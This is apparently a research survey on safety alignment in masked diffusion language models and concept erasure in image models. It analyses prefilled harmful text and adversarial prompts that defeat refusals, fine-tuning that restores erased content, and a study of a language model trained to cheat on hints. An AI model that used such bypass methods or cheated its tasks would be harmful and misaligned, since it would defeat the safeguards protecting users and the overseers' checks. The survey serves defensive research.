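An autoregressive model generates the first token of the response first. In a masked diffusion model, an early denoising step can fill a position near the end, and the opening can stay masked until late. An experiment on refusal therefore has to distinguish when the sampler commits a token (stops masking it) from the token's position in the response.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, repeated Qi and colleagues' divergence measurement on two aligned versions of LLaDA. They revealed harmful answers to 150 prompts one token at a time, in left-to-right order, in order of confidence and in random order, and compared each aligned model's prediction for the next revealed position with the base model's. In all three orders, the divergence was high in the earliest steps and soon fell. The random order is the most informative because its early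 steps fall on positions scattered over the whole response, so the high divergence there can't come from the opening words alone. However, the divergence may partly reflect the shortness of refusals, because an aligned model that expects to refuse may predict for most later positions that the response has already ended.

In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked when and where refusal words appeared in LLaDA and Dream, another masked diffusion language model. When the aligned models refused under normal sampling, "sorry" and "can't" were most often the top prediction within the first 8% of denoising steps and the first 2 to 8% of token positions.

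To separate the two, Wang and colleagues fixed a short phrase, either a refusal or an agreement to help, at different positions in the 128-token masked response before denoising began. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which a judge model classified the response as unsafe.

| Model and phrase | No phrase | At the start | 12.5% in | 25% in | 50% in | 75% in |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
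| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA aligned, agreement | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream aligned, agreement | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Inserting a refusal phrase three quarters of the way into the response still halved the LLaDA base model's rate of unsafe answers. In an autoregressive model, the phrase couldn't affect the text before it, because that text would already be written. But the judge also read the inserted phrase, so some of the improvement may come from the phrase making an otherwise unsafe response look safer.

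Wang and colleagues call this pattern shallow-step alignment, in which tokens committed in the earliest denoising steps strongly influence whether the response is safe, even if they aren't at its beginning. The results in the table support this for LLaDA, but position also matters. In Dream, a phrase in the second half of the response had only a small effect. Dream's developers initialized it with the weights of an autoregressive model, which might have left it more dependent on the opening, although the two models also differ in other ways.

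Since every phrase in the table was in place from the start, the comparison can't show how the effect depends on the step. Wang and colleagues tested this separately by checking, at a chosen step, whether "sorry" or "can't" was the top prediction at any masked position and, if so, committing it immediately. In the base models, doing this in the first few steps reduced unsafe answers, but doing it after step 8 made little difference. However, they didn't intervene when neither word was the top prediction at any masked position. If this happened more often at later steps, the effect would shrink simply because there were fewer interventions.

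In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by forcing the first position of LLaDA's response to "Sorry" at a set step, whatever the model predicted. They intervened at steps between 1 and 32 of a 64-step generation. Earlier interventions led to fewer unsafe answers, and an early one reduced them by about 23 percentage points more than one midway through generation. Wang and colleagues' table instead varies the position at a fixed step, so both step and position matter. A late "Sorry" also has to compete with text that the sampler has already committed, which is probably much of the reason that early steps matter.

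Intermediate denoising steps can also redirect a response, not just early ones. In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, Yamabe and Sakuma (2025) found that an affirmative token appearing at an intermediate step can steer the remaining denoising toward a harmful answer, even in an aligned model.

Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, found the opposite effect of position in LLaDA. They inserted phrases at the first, 40th, 80th, 120th and 160th tokens, and harmful answers became more common the later the phrase was inserted. When the phrase came first, the model often began by agreeing but soon went back to refusing. However, the wording also changed with position. The phrases at the first token were general expressions of agreement, while those at later positions came from the middle of a set of instructions. A phrase that presupposes earlier instructions may be harder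 to reconcile with a refusal. Wang and colleagues used the same words at every position, so their result is better evidence about the effect of position.

Xie and colleagues also recorded the order in which LLaDA fills its response. The average position of newly committed tokens rose almost linearly with the denoising step, for both harmless and harmful prompts. In ordinary use, the model therefore generates text roughly from left to right, and the early steps mostly fill the leading positions. The difference between shallow-step alignment and the shallow alignment of autoregressive models is clearest when someone fixes part of the response in advance or changes the sampling order.

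### Refusals that appear and disappear

An aligned diffusion model sometimes predicts a refusal during generation but still gives an unsafe answer. Wang and colleagues collected words that safety training had made more likely in the early steps and looked for them in the first 16 positions of each response. They counted a refusal signal if any such word was the top prediction at any step, whether or not the sampler committed it. They also measured persistence, the longest unbroken run of steps before commitment in which the combined probability of these words stayed above a threshold.

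| Responses | Refusal signal appeared | Refusal word committed | Average persistence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

The gap between the first two columns is large, but 98% probably overstates how often the model came close to refusing. One listed word as the top prediction at any of 16 positions was enough to count. The list for Dream also includes words such as "information", "really" and "important", which can easily occur in a helpful answer. Wang and colleagues removed words that were common in responses to harmless prompts, but those prompts were programming exercises, where few of these words would come up anyway. This objection applies less to the difference in persistence, because the same list and threshold were used for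 safe and unsafe responses.

The proposed remedy, refusal-aware early commitment, changes the sampler but not the model's weights. During the early steps, it checks positions near the start that are still masked. The sampler commits the most likely refusal word at a position if, for three steps in a row, refusal words there have enough combined probability, exceed words of agreement by a margin, and include one of the most likely candidates. The refusal signal, which would otherwise have faded, then becomes part of the context for the rest of the generation.

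The gains were moderate. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, LLaDA's rate of unsafe answers fell from 28.8% to 23.3%, and Dream's from 10.0% to 5.3%. On adversarial versions of the same requests, LLaDA's rate fell from 40.5% to 34.0%, and Dream's from 26.5% to 12.8%. Accuracy on school mathematics changed by at most 0.3 points. The method prevented about half of Dream's unsafe answers but less than a fifth of LLaDA's. We would expect larger reductions if nearly all unsafe answers had contained a usable refusal. Many of the signals were probably too weak or too brief to meet the method's conditions, and looser conditions could make the model refuse harmless requests.

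### The claim that unsafe content fades

*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like the reverse process. In its examples from LLaDA-1.5, words of agreement appeared in early denoising steps and were later replaced by a refusal. The paper argues that denoising gradually suppresses unsafe content, which makes diffusion language models harder to attack than autoregressive ones.

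Their measure is the distance to safety. If $x_t$ is the response at step $t$, with steps counting down to 0, and $S$ is the set of safe responses, the distance is

$$D(x_t)=1-P(x_t\in S).$$

Nobody can list all safe responses, so He et al. estimate the distance with keywords. At each denoising step, they draw several samples from the model and count a sample as safe if it contains an expression from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry", "I can't assist" or "illegal". The estimated distance is the share of samples that contain none of these expressions. Its average over 100 adversarial prompts fell as denoising progressed.

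They then assume that every step shrinks the distance by some factor:

$$D(x_{t-1})\le\alpha_t\,D(x_t),\qquad 0\le\alpha_t<1.$$

Multiplying the factors gives their main proposition. If an attack leaves the response at a distance of at most $\delta$ with $t^*$ steps to go, the final distance is at most $\delta\,\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_{t^*}$. With $\delta=1$ and 32 steps, this bound is 3% if every factor is 0.9, but 97% if every factor is 0.999, which the assumption also allows. The proposition therefore guarantees safety only if the factors are well below one, and it includes no argument that they are.

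The keyword test makes the measured decline hard to interpret. He and colleagues consider keywords unreliable for judging finished answers, because a model can add a disclaimer to harmful instructions or evade a question without using any listed phrase. Under one attack, 66% of LLaDA's answers contained no keyword, but a judge model rated only 18% of them harmful. For unfinished responses, the measured distance can also fall without any change in how often the model refuses. Suppose a model will end up writing "I can't assist" in 80% of runs and "Here are steps" in the other 20%. If a sample fills all three masked positions independently, the refusal comes out intact with a probability of only $0.8^3$, or 51%, and the distance is 49%. Once the sampler has committed the first word, the other two follow with certainty, and the average distance falls to 20%.

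A better measure would be the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe. Averaged over all runs with the same sampler, this probability stays the same from step to step. If 16% of runs end unsafely, the average is 16% at every step. Runs of the same prompt all start with the same probability, which then changes during each run until it reaches 0 or 1. Individual runs can still move from agreement to refusal, as in He and colleagues' examples, but other runs must become more likely to end unsafely, by enough to keep the average constant.

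He and colleagues also compare the product of the factors $\alpha_t$ across attacks and find that it is close to one for the attacks that work best. They estimate each factor as the ratio of two consecutive distances, so the intermediate distances cancel in the product and leave the final distance divided by the first. The comparison therefore repeats the finding that the distance stayed high under those attacks and can't explain it. Some adversarial prompts get harmful answers from diffusion language models in most attempts, so denoising offers no general protection.

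The evidence that diffusion models are harder to attack is also indirect. LLaDA-1.5 gave unsafe answers to 16% of the prompts from one automated attack, while He and colleagues cite a rate of about 50% for the autoregressive Llama-3-8B. The two models differ in training data and safety training. He and colleagues also made LLaDA-1.5 generate strictly from left to right for this test, which removed much of the difference in how the two models generate text.

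### Predictions and committed tokens

Early unsafe content can fade if the sampler hasn't committed it, which resolves much of the apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that early tokens decide the outcome. Uncommitted predictions can change completely at the next step, but a committed word stays, at least in the standard samplers for LLaDA and Dream, and every later prediction depends on it. Li and colleagues call this denoising-path dependence.

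If He and colleagues used the standard sampler, the words of agreement that faded into a refusal in their examples must therefore have been predictions for positions that were still masked. Refusals can fade in the same way, as they did in nearly all the unsafe answers that Wang and colleagues examined. Any uncommitted prediction can fade, and fading doesn't favor safety.

The proposition, however, conflicts with the experiments. It implies that an unsafe influence matters less the more steps remain to correct it, so a phrase fixed before the first step should matter least. In the aligned LLaDA model, fixing a phrase of agreement at the start of the response before the first step raised the share of unsafe answers from 1.3% to 93.9%. The assumption that every step brings the response closer to safety can't hold for text fixed in this way.

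Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, measured harmful content by comparing LLaDA's internal state at each token with a direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless text, rather than by counting keywords. In the first block of the response, the harmful signal was weak in the early steps and strongest in the late ones. They then tracked tokens whose signal was above the level of harmless text when the sampler committed them. After 32 more steps, 80% of these tokens were still above that level in responses that ended up unsafe, compared with 64% in responses where the attack failed.

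A committed word doesn't change, so a fall in its score must come from the text around it. The word "steps", for example, could look harmful at first and harmless once the rest of the sentence is a refusal. The surrounding text can therefore make the network's representation of a committed word somewhat less harmful, but scores fell for only about a third of the risky tokens in the failed attacks and for an even smaller share in the successful ones.

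### Training on partly harmful responses

When the responses in refusal training data are refusals, a masked diffusion model never encounters a partly written harmful answer during that training, even though it sees text at every level of masking. Hiding some of the words in a refusal leaves a partly written refusal. Qi and colleagues found the same gap in the training of autoregressive models.

Jeung and colleagues' method, A2D, masks a random share of the tokens in harmful responses and trains the model to predict the end-of-text token at every masked position. For safe responses, the model learns to restore the original tokens as usual. The share of masked tokens ranges from almost none to all of them, so the model learns to stop at any step and in any order of generation.

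They applied A2D to already aligned models and compared it with three other kinds of further training. These were ordinary refusal training on harmful prompts, supervised fine-tuning on safe examples only, and VRPO, a preference method designed to reduce random error in the likelihood estimates of diffusion language models. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from LLaDA on HarmBench.

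| Further training | Nothing fixed in advance | Harmful opening fixed | Harmful text fixed throughout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 14.6 | 69.6 | 82.9 |
| Refusal training | 5.0 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Safe examples only | 44.0 | 56.9 | 78.8 |
| VRPO | 2.5 | 9.0 | 45.0 |
| A2D | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Refusal training helped with direct requests but did almost nothing once harmful text was in place, as expected if alignment is shallow. Fine-tuning on safe examples alone tripled the rate of unsafe answers to direct requests. VRPO's effect lasted much further into generation in this model, but when Jeung and colleagues used it on LLaDA-1.5, the rate of unsafe answers after a harmful opening fell only from 67.7% to 57.3%. A2D reduced the rate on LLaDA-1.5 to 3.8%. With A2D, divergence from the base model also stayed high throughout generation in all three orders. The judged answers are again the stronger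 evidence, because high divergence is expected when a model has learned to predict the end of the text where the base model continues.

The A2D models lost little capability. LLaDA's general knowledge score fell from 66.6 to 66.2 and its mathematics score from 41.4 to 40.6, while its coding score rose. On a standard test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the A2D models refused none. On 70 long prompts of the same kind, LLaDA's rate of helpful answers fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, but LLaDA-1.5's rose from 45.7% to 54.3%.

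Yamabe and Sakuma similarly train the model to return to a safe response from intermediate states that already contain harmful tokens. Xie and colleagues reward LLaDA for placing a refusal and an end-of-text token between the 20th and the 60th token, so that a response with a harmful opening would at least end early.

The recovery examples of Qi and colleagues and the training data of A2D both put the model in the middle of a harmful response and teach it to stop. The recovery examples reduced harmful continuations from more than half to a few percent in an autoregressive model, and A2D did the same in masked diffusion models. Shallow alignment therefore seems to result more from the lack of such examples in training than from either way of generating text. The models, prompts and judges differed, so the results can't show which architecture is easier to correct.

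### Reopening tokens during decoding

A masked diffusion sampler can mask a committed token again and let the model replace it, which ordinary autoregressive sampling doesn't do. DiffuGuard uses this re-masking, together with some added randomness, to make an existing model safer without further training.

The randomness addresses competition within a single step. Under adversarial prompts, Li and colleagues found that words of refusal and words of agreement could both have high probabilities inside LLaDA, at different positions. The usual sampler commits the predictions with the highest confidence, so a slightly less confident refusal loses. Choosing positions at random reduced unsafe answers on one set of adversarial prompts from 24.0% to 20.7%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 74.7% to 63.9%. DiffuGuard therefore mixes the confidence $c_i$ of each prediction with a random number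 $R_i$ between 0 and 1 and keeps the predictions with the highest

$$(1-\alpha_n)\,c_i+\alpha_n R_i,\qquad \alpha_n=\alpha_0\Big(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\Big).$$

Here $n$ is the current step, counted upwards, and $N$ is the total number of steps. The weight of the random part starts at $\alpha_0$ and falls to zero, so most of the randomness comes in the early steps, which matter most for refusal. With this schedule, 21.0% of answers were unsafe, and accuracy in mathematics was 71.7%.

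The second part checks the first block of the response after the model has written it. Li and colleagues compare the network's average internal state for the full prompt with its state for the underlying request alone. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the sampler masks a random part of the block again, and the model fills it in with the previous words ruled out. The check needs a copy of the underlying request without the text around it, and a developer might not have one.

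Against two attacks aimed at diffusion models, this second part did nearly all the work:

| Sampler for LLaDA | Unsafe answers, first attack | Unsafe answers, second attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 93.7% | 98.7% |
| Randomness only | 90.0% | 98.1% |
| Checking and reopening only | 63.1% | 51.9% |
| Both | 59.6% | 51.9% |

Randomness can change which predictions the sampler commits next, but it can't remove harmful text that is already there. Reopening tokens had a large effect, which fits the view that unsafe content persists because the sampler commits to it. However, the sampler also ruled out the old words, which might have helped by itself, so this isn't a clean test of that view.

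DiffuGuard lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 47.9% to 27.8% across four models and six kinds of adversarial prompts. The rate was 14.7%, the figure given in the paper's summary, when a safety reminder was also added to the prompt.

Lee and colleagues retested DiffuGuard as a baseline for their own method, using different attacks and judge models. For LLaDA, it reduced the average rate of unsafe answers on three sets of requests by 7 to 11 percentage points. For Dream, the rate rose on all three, from 18.5% to 42.2%, from 21.3% to 43.4% and from 21.0% to 38.0%. Li and colleagues had reported a fall from 34.9% to 7.6% for the same model. Lee and colleagues stood to benefit if a competing method performed poorly, and settings such as the threshold may not carry over from one setup to another. Still, the model doesn't necessarily fill reopened positions with safer words, since it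 draws the replacements from the same weights and mostly from the same context.

Their own method masks the whole first block again, along with 80% of the prompt, and shifts the network's internal state toward refusal while the model rewrites the text. It reduced the average rates by 19 to 26 points on LLaDA, but by only 1 to 3 points on Dream.

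## Experiments on whether suppressed behavior returns

Suppose the robot now passes almost every obstacle on the left, and its owners later train it to dock at a charger. None of the docking examples shows a right-hand pass, but afterwards the robot sometimes goes right again. Researchers have looked for this kind of return in image and language models. They suppress a behavior, make a seemingly harmless change, such as further training, new random noise or a different prompt, and measure how often the behavior reappears.

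### Erased pictures after further training

Concept erasure trains or edits an image model so that it no longer depicts a chosen subject. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) used seven methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model, and then fine-tuned the edited models on other images. After erasing 100 celebrities, for instance, they trained each model for 1,000 steps on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. They then prompted each model for portraits of the erased people and counted how many a face-recognition program could identify.

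The methods change the model in different ways. ESD trains it to steer away from the concept. If $\varepsilon^*$ is the original network's noise prediction, $c$ a prompt that names the concept and $\varnothing$ an empty prompt, the edited network learns to predict

$$\varepsilon^*(x_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,[\varepsilon^*(x_t,c)-\varepsilon^*(x_t,\varnothing)]$$

when the prompt is $c$, with $\eta$ setting the strength. UCE involves no training. It calculates a single change to the cross-attention weights, through which the prompt influences the picture, so that a celebrity's name has the effect of a general phrase such as "a person". MACE combines a calculated edit with training, and the other four methods rely on training alone. The table shows the percentage of test images that still contained the erased content, before and after the further training.

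| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Iron Man | Unsafe content |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 35.5 | 0 → 10.0 | not tested |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 0 → 10.0 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 0 → 13.3 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 0 → 36.7 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
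| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 0 → 0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

EraseDiff and UCE both initially reduced recognition of the celebrities to about zero, but further training raised it to 69% with EraseDiff and only 0.4% with UCE, so initial suppression doesn't explain how much recognition returned. The further training usually used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, but for the UCE models it changed all the weights, which is a harder test. UCE's results on unsafe content also changed little, but this doesn't show that its suppression lasts, because it had hardly suppressed that content in the first place.

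Erased concepts can return after very little training. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, some returned within 20 training steps. Fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts for something else produced an erased object, such as a car instead of an airplane.

Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the new images as unrelated to the erased concepts, but the celebrity images are of the same kind as the erased concepts. Both the training and test prompts included "A portrait of" followed by a name. Training on these images is therefore more like retraining the robot on other obstacles than teaching it to dock.

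Even a concept that doesn't return may still be in the network. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) restored some erased concepts, including several that UCE had suppressed. They changed no weights and only added directions taken from the original model's internal activity.

### A linear model of the return

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the return with a much simpler model, in which a single matrix $W$ predicts the noise $\varepsilon$ in a noisy image $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$. The erased concept occupies a set of directions $C$ in the space of images. After perfect erasure, $W$ predicts no noise along these directions, so $P_CW=0$, where $P_C$ is the projection onto $C$. The gradients from the new training images span another set of directions, $S$. The main result is a lower bound on the part of the new gradient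 that lies in the erased directions:

$$\|P_C\nabla_W\mathcal L_t\|\ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}.$$

The quantity $\gamma$ measures the overlap between $S$ and $C$. If each is a single direction, $\gamma$ is the squared cosine of the angle between them. At an angle of 80 degrees, $\gamma$ is 0.03, and with $\alpha_t=0.5$ the gradient is at least 0.25. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap makes some return of the suppressed behavior inevitable.

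The bound holds, but overlap isn't what produces the gradient in this model. With $\Sigma_t$ for the covariance of the noisy images, the gradient is exactly

$$P_C\nabla_W\mathcal L_t=2P_C\big(W\Sigma_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I\big)=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_C.$$

The formula no longer depends on the new images, so the weights along the erased directions start to change whatever those images show. This happens because the network has to predict noise in every direction, and the erased network predicts none along $C$.

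A change in these weights doesn't necessarily restore the concept. Suppose the new images have variance $\lambda$ along one erased direction, independently of the others. Training then moves the weight for that direction toward

$$w=\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\alpha_t\lambda+1-\alpha_t}.$$

If $\lambda=0$, the trained network removes everything along this direction as noise, so the concept stays absent. If $\lambda$ equals the variance in the original training images, the weight returns to its original value. So overlap does matter, through what the new images contain. For example, ten other celebrities probably differ from one another in many of the same facial features as the erased hundred do.

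A second bound implies that weights change most along directions in which the images vary little. With $\alpha_t=0.9$, for example, the weight $w$ is 0.32 when the variance is 1 and 2.9 when it is 0.01. This larger change comes mostly from the network learning that the direction contains only noise, though Suriyakumar and colleagues interpret it as a stronger return. The linear model also has no prompts, so it can't explain why UCE, which edits the effect of a name, lasted so much better than ESD.

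### Attempts to make erasure last

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, used further training that was much less related to the erased concept. They erased guns from Stable Diffusion, then used DreamBooth, a common method for adding a new subject, to teach the model to draw a particular dog from four pictures. The table gives three measures, in percent, of how often guns still appeared. UDA and P4D are attacks that search for prompts to bring the concept back.

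| Method | ASR | UDA | P4D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ESD | 2 → 24 | 20 → 51 | 47 → 24 |
| UCE | 8 → 10 | 36 → 48 | 8 → 14 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 → 14 | 10 → 48 | 15 → 16 |
| ResAlign | 4 → 8 | 36 → 56 | 20 → 22 |
| SHACE | 0 → 6 | 10 → 16 | 2 → 8 |

Training on pictures of a dog can therefore bring back images of guns, although with ESD the first measure rose far less than recognition of the erased celebrities had. We would expect that difference if shared content drives the return, but the two experiments also used different tests and amounts of training. The same training raised ESD's other two measures but halved its P4D rate, so a study that used only the P4D rate could have reached the opposite conclusion.

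SHACE is Li and colleagues' own method. It rests on the observation that further training changes some attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, much less than others. They compare a head's main output directions before training, $U_0$, with those at a later point, $U_s$, using

$$\frac{\|U_0^\top U_s\|_F^2}{r},$$

where $r$ is the number of directions and 1 means no change. They also check whether the size of the output stays the same. In erased models, further training left the outputs of the stable heads closer to those of the original model than the outputs of other heads. An erasure that relies on changing stable heads may therefore be easy to undo, so SHACE freezes the 30 most stable ones while it erases the concept.

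The paper's control experiments only partly support this explanation. With no frozen heads, the ASR rose from 0% to 34% after DreamBooth training. Freezing the 30 most stable heads limited the rise to 6 points, but freezing 30 random heads limited it to 2, and freezing the 30 least stable heads to 4. Choosing stable heads mattered mainly for resistance to the UDA attack before any further training. Freezing heads during erasure seems to limit the rise in ASR whether or not those heads are stable.

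**Hardening an erased model.** In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) take a model from which another method has already erased a subject and train it for 100 more steps. Before this training, they run the model on prompts for subjects that look like the erased one, such as pearls and eggs if the erased subject is a golf ball. At each layer, they find the main directions of the inputs these prompts produce and write $P$ for the projection onto those directions. Each hardening step then replaces the gradient $\nabla$ with $\nabla-\nabla P$, so the layer's response to inputs in those directions stays the same.

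To test whether the erased concept would return, the researchers fine-tuned the models in ten stages, starting with subjects close in meaning to the erased one and moving to more distant ones. They generated the fine-tuning images with a different model so that the original model's output couldn't contaminate them. A concept counted as returned when a classifier recognized it in at least 30% of images and the images matched their prompts nearly as well as the original model's did.

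| Erasure method | Concept | Return without hardening | Return with hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, all weights except cross-attention | Van Gogh's style | Stage 6 | None |
| ESD, all weights except cross-attention | Golf ball | Stage 1 | Stage 4 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | Van Gogh's style | None | None |
| ESD, cross-attention only | Golf ball | Stage 4 | Stage 4 |
| Receler | Both | None | None |
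| UCE | Van Gogh's style | None | None |

UCE never erased the golf ball, which still appeared in 80% of images before any further training. The two versions of ESD change different weights, and in both cases the erasure lasted longer with the version that changed only cross-attention. Suriyakumar and colleagues also varied which weights ESD changed and found that the cross-attention weights mattered most.

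Hardening worked best for Van Gogh's style, where the highest recognition rate fell from 71.4% to 28.6%, just below the 30% threshold for counting the style as having returned. Judging from the published percentages, each stage probably had about 20 images, so one more recognizable Van Gogh would have put the rate above the threshold.

The projection constrains only the 100 hardening steps. Anyone who fine-tunes the model afterwards can move its weights in any direction, so the projection doesn't guarantee that later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure, although Aladawi and colleagues write that it does. For the ESD models, hardening also continues the erasure training. Repeating the experiment with 100 extra steps but no projection would separate the effect of the projection from that of the extra training.

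### Different noise with the same weights

Erased content can also appear without further training. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn noise into a picture in a single step. For a given prompt, the noise input determines the picture, so whatever survives the erasure comes from a region of the noise inputs, as the right-hand route does in a flow-based robot.

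They erased explicit content from one such model, SD-Turbo, and tested it on 200 prompts, once with a fixed noise seed for each prompt and once with 20 different seeds. The table gives the percentage of images that a classifier labeled explicit. For the original model, the rates were 56.0% with fixed seeds and 51.3% with 20 seeds.

| Erasure method | One seed | 20 seeds | One seed, trained on chosen noise | 20 seeds, trained on chosen noise |
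|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AGE | 6.5 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| EAP | 6.0 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| Receler | 22.0 | 16.9 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| ESD | 16.0 | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.6 |
| ACE | 13.5 | 14.0 | 10.5 | 5.2 |

Testing with a single seed can understate or overstate the failure rate (it overstated Receler's), and it provides little evidence about any particular prompt. With 20 seeds per prompt, AGE failed in 9.4% of images. If these failures were spread at random over prompts and seeds, 86% of the prompts would fail at least once. The real share is likely lower because failures probably cluster on certain prompts, but many prompts that pass with one seed could fail with another.

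The last two columns show the remedy that Komaei Koma and colleagues propose. Before each update, they adjust the noise input by gradient ascent until the picture closely matches the prompt for the erased concept, with a penalty that keeps the noise close to an ordinary Gaussian sample. They then train the model to erase the concept starting from that noise. For ESD, this lowered the failure rate to 8.6%, while the same number of updates with random noise left it at 20.3%, so the improvement came from the choice of noise. AGE and EAP appear to get worse with one fixed seed, but only by two images each, and both improve in the 20-seed test.

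Most of these failures occur with ordinary noise. All the test seeds came from the ordinary distribution, so the content had never become rare enough to count as erased. Even after Receler's improved training, the content appeared in 1.6% of images, and someone who controls the noise input might find it quickly with a similar search.

### Erasure in flow-based and autoregressive image models

The experiments described so far all used diffusion models. *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that most earlier methods transfer poorly to flow-based models because they depend on the design of particular diffusion networks or on random sampling steps. Two newer methods train the flow-based model FLUX directly. EraseAnything trains LoRA matrices, and Minimalist optimizes the finished picture and masks selected neurons. Some earlier methods can still be adapted,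 and Zhang and colleagues compare their method with versions of ESD and UCE adapted to FLUX.

Their own method acts only during sampling. At each step it computes the velocity for a harmless substitute and the velocity for the unwanted concept, and takes the difference $\Delta v$. It then measures how far the user's velocity $v$ points along this difference:

$$s=v\cdot\frac{\Delta v}{\|\Delta v\|}.$$

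A strongly negative $s$ means that the picture is heading toward the unwanted concept. If $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the sampler adds a correction of length $\gamma(\tau-s)$ toward the substitute, where $\gamma$ now sets the strength. With the published settings, $\tau=-15$ and $\gamma=3$, an $s$ of −20 gets a correction of 15, which raises it to −5. The correction doesn't change the weights, so a user who leaves it out gets the original model back, just as removing a steering network restores a robot's old policy.

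Autoregressive image models present a different difficulty. In *Closing the Safety Gap*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied Infinity, which predicts a coarse version of the picture and then adds finer detail, with each level depending on the previous ones. To remove a style from a diffusion model, the usual approach trains the edited model to give the same prediction for "a painting in the style of Van Gogh" as the original gives for "a painting". When this approach was applied to Infinity, small mismatches at the coarse levels accumulated until the pictures became incoherent.

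The method gives the edited model the coarse levels of a harmless picture during training, so that it only has to learn to ignore the unwanted words in the prompt. It also leaves out tokens that are already nearly right and penalizes changes in the model's response to harmless prompts. Recognition of the erased objects fell from 94.2% to 4.4%, while recognition of other objects stayed almost the same. ESD, adapted to the same setup, erased the objects about as well but damaged the others more. UCE hardly worked, leaving recognition at 92.8%.

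*OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) adapts ESD's formula to models that generate a picture one token at a time, replacing noise predictions with scores for the next token. A direct translation compares a sequence generated with the prompt to one generated without it. After a few tokens the two show different pictures, so their difference no longer isolates the concept. In a test with the Coca-Cola brand, image quality collapsed well before the brand disappeared.

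OBLIVIATE changes training so that it computes both predictions from the same partly generated picture, covers every token of the sequence, and matches the whole distribution over next tokens instead of a single best token. These changes reduced the rate of nudity in pictures from the model Liquid from 91.6% to 3.2% on a set of adversarial prompts. Because the partly generated pictures already contain the unwanted concept, the model also learns how to continue after a bad beginning, which ordinary refusal training leaves out.

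Results like these measure how well a method suppresses content at first, but not whether the content would return after harmless fine-tuning. The retraining evidence described above comes from versions of Stable Diffusion that denoise in many steps, so it can't show whether erasure would survive retraining better in flow-based or autoregressive image models.

### Further training of language models

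*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) taught two autoregressive language models to cheat by following hints that pointed to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. The researchers then suppressed the cheating in several ways, including three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on worked solutions that ignored the hint, GRPO rewarded correct answers, and gradient ascent made the cheating answers less likely.

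Their own method, PEARL, extends GRPO. It saves cheating answers from the original cheating model, cuts them off at random points, and has the model continue from these partial answers as well as answer from scratch. Continuations that reach the correct answer earn a reward. As with the recovery examples for refusal, the model learns to recover from a bad start, but it generates its own recovery instead of copying a prepared text.

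Two retraining tests followed, one using 6,000 examples of unrelated reasoning and the other using the original cheating examples. The table shows how often, in percent, a hint turned a correct answer from GPT-OSS-20B into the wrong one. The rate was 26.1% before He and colleagues taught the model to cheat and 70.3% afterwards.

| Suppression method | After suppression | After 6,000 reasoning examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
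|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 11.1 | 35.5 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 4.1 | 21.8 |

PEARL had the lowest cheating rate throughout, but these figures don't show that its suppression resists retraining better. The reasoning examples roughly doubled the rate for all three methods, raising the log-odds of cheating by about 0.7. The cheating examples raised the log-odds by 2.6 for PEARL and by 2.1 to 2.2 for the other two. By this measure, PEARL's advantage comes from its lower starting rate. The estimates are rough because the test had only 200 questions, so a rate of 2% corresponds to just four of them.

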